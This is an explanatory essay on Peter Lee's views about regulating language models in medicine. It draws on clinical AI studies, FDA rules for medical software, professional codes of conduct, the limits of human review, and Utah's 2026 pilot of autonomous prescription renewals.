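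Chatbots do much worse when ordinary people ask the questions. Bean, Payne, Parsons and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. Some used one of three chatbots, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. The chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the full scenarios directly. People using the same chatbots named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. Users often left out important details, and they didn't always pick up on a correct suggestion. Conversations with simulated patients didn't predict these failures. The chatbots date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions, but the study is clear evidence that a high exam score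 doesn't show whether a system is useful to patients.

Doctors have had similar but milder trouble. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo, Hom and colleagues (2024) randomised 50 doctors to work through cases with or without GPT-4. Their median scores were 76% with it and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone did better than either group. This is probably the study Bubeck described to Lee, and if so, the five-point gain he reported for doctors using ChatGPT overstated the benefit. The trial is evidence against the assumption that a doctor and a good model work well together, at least when the doctor has to stop and type questions.

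*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness, Adan and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in Nairobi that was closer to what Lee had proposed. The researchers worked with OpenAI and the clinic chain Penda Health to test a tool that runs in the background of the medical record. It checks the clinician's work at several points in a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal, but the clinician makes the final decision. The study compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool.

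That is good evidence for the AI verifier, and it came from the kind of large comparison that Kohane had expected to be difficult. The tool was also checking a person's work, so it was less likely to miss the same errors as the writer than a second session of GPT-4 checking the first would be. It is less clear whether patients got healthier. At follow-up, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool said they were not feeling better, against 4.3% in the other group, and the difference was too small to rule out chance.

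## How did Lee think language models in medicine should be regulated?

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices as well as drugs. By law a product is a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. That can include a program with no hardware of its own, which regulators call software as a medical device.

### How the FDA handled medical software in 2023

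How the FDA regulated medical software depended almost entirely on its intended use, meaning the maker's statement of what it was for, who would use it and on which patients. The FDA sorted devices into three classes by risk and wanted more evidence for those with higher risk. Most AI devices went through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

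IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, is an example of the regulatory system working well. NEJM Group describes it as the first FDA-authorised device that does not require a physician. It does one task, so researchers could test it on patients whose eyes specialists had also graded. Lee's own example came from Microsoft's work with Adaptive Biotechnologies on a system that recognises patterns in the receptors of immune cells. The questions it had to answer each had a single right answer, and the team could freeze the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that the version under review stayed the same.

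On episode 36 of *Few and Far Between*, a podcast about rare disease research, Kohane said the FDA had approved well over 500 AI tools this way, mostly for imaging. None of them was a large language model.

Congress had also exempted some software that advises doctors. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, such software is not a medical device if it meets several conditions. For example, it must not analyse medical images, and the doctor must be able to review the basis for a recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software. The exemption covers advice to professionals but not to patients.

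GPT-4 fitted this system badly because nobody sold it as a medical product. OpenAI's usage policy at the time told customers not to use its models to diagnose or treat people. A doctor who asked GPT-4 for a diagnosis was therefore using it in a way OpenAI had ruled out, and the FDA doesn't regulate how doctors practise. Goldberg later called this "off label" use, the term for prescribing a drug for a purpose the FDA has not approved.

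### Rules for people, not machines

Lee set out his position on Microsoft's podcast the day after the Grand Rounds episode. He thought that the FDA was getting close to a solid framework for older kinds of machine learning, but that its methods of clinical validation did not work for GPT-4. He said you had to ask how on earth you would regulate GPT-4 before asking whether to do it.

Lee compared GPT-4 to a doctor's brain in a box. He knew of no framework for validating the brain of Jim Weinstein, a spine surgeon and colleague at Microsoft, if someone were to put it in a box. He admitted that many listeners would object to the phrase "brain in a box" and said he was being overdramatic on purpose.

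Lee concluded that, for the time being, the rules should apply to the people using the models. Doctors, nurses, receptionists, insurance adjusters and hospital administrators all needed guidelines on appropriate use. He wanted the medical community to write these guidelines and, if necessary, enforce them through medical licensing and other certification. He thought it would be a mistake for regulators to impose their own rules at that point. In the meantime, he thought universities should study how to validate the models themselves. If they succeeded, the FDA might one day certify a new kind of device, which he tentatively called an "AI MD", and it could take some of the burden off people.

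Part of Lee's technical argument is weak. He contrasted the frozen Adaptive model with a system "in constant evolution", but the weights of a released language model don't change while people use it, and OpenAI offered developers a fixed, dated version of GPT-4. Lee said in the same conversation that GPT-4 was not learning actively. Congress had also begun to deal with updates in December 2022, when it let device makers get planned changes approved in advance.

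His better argument, that people can ask GPT-4 anything, applies to the general model but not to every product built on it. A tool that uses GPT-4 only to draft discharge summaries has a defined task and defined users, and testers can count its mistakes. Lee discussed the model and the people using it but said little about products, which are what the FDA is used to regulating.

He also worried about the harm caution could do. The book's ninth chapter, "Safety First", calls for guardrails but warns that they must not keep the benefits from people who need them. Kohane opens the previous chapter with the story of the first patient to die in his arms, and Lee remembered that opening as an account of the many small delays in getting new medical technology approved.

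Lee was not against government involvement in AI generally. At Countway Library he said that people at OpenAI and Microsoft had been frustrated for years that the world did not take the risks of AI seriously enough. At the same event, Goldberg went further and backed Altman's idea of an international body like the one for nuclear power. Lee asked for restraint in regulating AI in medicine because he thought nobody yet knew what a sensible rule would be.

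### What the profession did with the job

Lee has since worked with the National Academy of Medicine, an independent body that advises the US government, which has been writing a code of conduct for AI in health care. Laura Adams, who leads the project, described it in *Laws, norms, and ethics for AI in health* (Lee, Ravitsky and colleagues, 2025), an episode of Lee's podcast series. Her team reviewed at least 60 existing sets of principles and found that few covered monitoring an AI system after a hospital started using it. The team then reduced its own principles to six commitments, such as protecting human health and connection, and sharing risks and benefits fairly.

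The code is close to what Lee had asked for, but it is voluntary. Adams wants organisations to use it as a "touchstone" for writing their own. Lee had been willing to tie the rules to a doctor's licence, which would have given them much more force.

Vardit Ravitsky, a bioethicist who heads the Hastings Center for Bioethics and sits on the committee for the code, told Lee that each hospital was buying and introducing AI on its own. She saw nobody collecting information on which tools hospitals chose or how the tools performed. Some hospitals told patients that software was recording their visit, and others did not think they had to.

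Her own research shows why somebody needs to settle such questions. She and her colleagues surveyed hundreds of people about electronic messages from a clinic. People preferred the messages written by AI, which were longer and conveyed more empathy, but were less satisfied once they learned that AI had written them. When the researchers didn't name the author, satisfaction stayed as high as for a human clinician, probably because people assumed that a clinician had written the message. A clinic that cared only about satisfaction scores would therefore use AI without saying so. Ravitsky thinks that patients have a right to know, at least until such messages are so common that everyone expects them. A disclosure rule like this is a good example of the rules for people that Lee had in mind, and writing one doesn't require solving the problem of the brain in a box.

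### Do reviewers stay careful?

Lee's approach relied heavily on keeping a human in the loop, meaning that a person reviews the AI's output before anyone acts on it. A passage from the book, read out in Microsoft Research's *Empowering patients and healthcare consumers in the age of generative AI* (2025), says cautiously that this looks like the solution "at least for now" and that it matters which humans are in the loop.

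People find it hard to keep checking something that is nearly always right. Suppose one AI-written note in 500 contains a serious error, and a doctor signs 20 notes a day. One of those notes will contain a serious error about once every five weeks. If the software becomes ten times more accurate, this will happen about once a year, and by then few people would still be reading every line. There are still fewer errors overall, but the doctor catches a smaller share of them.

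Kohane expected doctors to check AI-written notes less over time. On Microsoft Research's podcast in May 2025, he said that doctors in trials of AI note-taking might check every line, but that with other technologies people inspected the output much less once the attention had moved on, "for the better and for the worse."

Reviewers can also be careful in the wrong cases, so a fair model and a conscientious doctor can still produce an unfair result. Roxana Daneshjou, the Stanford dermatologist, told Lee about a study in which doctors diagnosed skin disease with help from an AI system that was equally accurate on light and dark skin. In some situations the doctors became more accurate on both, but the gap in accuracy grew. They trusted the AI more often on white skin, even though the researchers had told them it was fair.

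Lee gave his best answer at a health care conference later in 2023. According to Fierce Healthcare's *'It can be life or death'* (2023), he advised doctors and nurses to do their own work first and then use AI as a "second set of eyes". This removes much of the problem, because the doctor has already thought about the case before seeing the AI's suggestion. The study of Nairobi clinics, where a tool checked clinicians' work and errors fell, also supports this advice.

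But following the advice loses most of the time savings, and it doesn't suit note-taking, the use that has spread fastest, where the AI writes first and the doctor checks. Commercial pressure also works against the advice. Matthew Lungren, who works on health care at Microsoft, told Lee that note-taking systems had long needed a person to correct the output, and that this "can't scale". He meant extra staff behind the scenes, not the doctor who signs the note, but the doctor's time is even more expensive.

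Daneshjou's own practice suggests a narrower rule. She uses language models for letters to insurers, where she or her nurse supplies the facts and can quickly check that the letter includes them all. She has turned down an AI scribe because writing notes is part of how she thinks, and she has sometimes realised something about a complex case while writing them. In a 2024 survey by her group, 65% of dermatologists said they used language models in their practice. She was a little nervous that some used them to educate themselves, since errors are harder to spot in a subject you are still learning.

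Ravitsky pointed out that patients already depend on a black box, the doctor's brain. They don't know whether their doctor is tired or has kept up with the research, and medical errors kill many people. She warned against "AI exceptionalism", holding AI to such a high standard that nobody benefits from it. That is a fair reply to anyone who demands perfect review, but it doesn't help with choosing between a good reviewing arrangement and a bad one.

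### Patients without a clinician

Rules enforced through medical licences don't protect a person who asks a chatbot about a rash at home, which is the biggest weakness in Lee's 2023 position. The book warns that leaving patients to their own devices can be "rife with pitfalls", citing years of experience with "Dr. Google" and with misinformation during the pandemic. In the later British study, people using chatbots did no better than people without them, which suggests that the worry was justified.

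Lee returned to this in 2025, when he told Adams that current regulation assumes an expert user, such as a doctor or licensed nurse. The range of possible harm seemed wider to him when a consumer uses the technology, but he didn't propose a remedy. Adams called patients' use of AI unstoppable and wanted to work out how patients could use it safely, without making them feel that someone was taking the tools away.

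The best argument against regulating patients' use of chatbots is that many patients can't get a doctor's appointment for months and may otherwise get no advice at all. That is a reason not to ban medical questions, but a poor reason to exempt companies from testing how well ordinary people do with their chatbots, since only the companies can change how a chatbot asks about missing symptoms or tells someone to go to hospital.

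### Microsoft's interest in the answer

Lee may have believed his argument, but it also suited his employer, which had a large stake in OpenAI. If the rules apply only to users, companies can sell a model without any review, and doctors may take the blame for errors in a system whose training data they can't inspect.

In his defence, Lee wanted doctors, not technology companies, to have the power, and Microsoft had taken Adaptive's system through FDA review when the process fitted. Validating a general model was also difficult, regardless of who raised the problem.

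The medical profession has financial interests too. Kohane said at Countway Library that American hospitals earn more when they do more to a patient, so an AI that recommends fewer procedures threatens some people's income. He predicted that those who resisted it would say they were concerned about larger dangers. If he is right, guidelines written by the profession could protect its income, which is a reason to involve an outside regulator as well.

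In the May 2025 discussion, Goldberg asked Lee whether the big AI companies were monitoring their own models for harm, or even thinking about it. Lee replied that evaluation had not become much deeper since the days of the medical licensing exam, and that this was a big issue related to regulation. He didn't say whether anyone was doing the monitoring.

### How Lee's view changed

In March 2023 Lee confidently called regulation at that stage a mistake, but by 2025 he was less sure. He said of the book's chapter on regulation, "honestly, we didn't have ideas". He and his co-authors couldn't see how anyone would regulate GPT-4, so they printed a conversation with GPT-4 about the problem, and he doubted that any of them had been satisfied with the result.

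Adams raised two newer ideas with Lee. The first came from David Blumenthal, a former national coordinator for health information technology, and Bakul Patel, who had led digital health at the FDA before moving to Google. They asked whether to regulate generative AI like a licensed clinician. It would have to train, pass tests, keep up with the literature and report its performance, and someone would have to answer for its mistakes. This closely resembles Lee's "AI MD", except that the checks continue after the licence is granted. The second was a regulatory sandbox, in which a regulator lets companies try a product under relaxed rules and close supervision. Lee was interested but committed himself to neither idea. He mainly added points about the risk to consumers and the link between poor evaluation and poor regulation.

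### The FDA and Utah in 2026

The FDA moved towards lighter rules for software that advises doctors in January 2026, when it revised its guidance on the Cures Act exemption. Its 2022 guidance had generally treated software that gives a doctor one specific recommendation as a device. Now the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The exemption still depends on a human in the loop, because the doctor must be able to review the reasoning, and it does not cover software that advises patients. JAMA Health Forum's *The Evolution of Artificial Intelligence and Regulation*, a May 2026 interview with the Stanford law professor Michelle Mello, starts from the view that AI has outpaced most US health policy oversight.

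Utah has gone further and taken the doctor out of some individual decisions. A state pilot lets an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions. Under the terms announced in January 2026, doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system works alone. Utah has room to experiment because states license doctors and decide who may prescribe, although software that treats patients may also count as a device under federal law. In April, Doctronic's chief medical officer, Byron Crowe, argued on the NEJM Group podcast where Lee had been interviewed that autonomous renewals could streamline care while keeping clinical oversight, though he was describing his own company's product.

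The staged review resembles how a hospital supervises a new doctor, and the pilot is a small version of the "AI MD" that Lee had left for the future. The pilot is possible because its system, unlike GPT-4, has a narrow, defined task.

Even if doctors find no serious errors in 250 renewals, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, at 95% confidence and assuming the reviewers miss nothing. That rate may be acceptable for a medicine that does little harm when wrongly renewed. If a wrong renewal could put someone in hospital, a state would want to see thousands of reviewed cases before letting doctors stop checking renewals.
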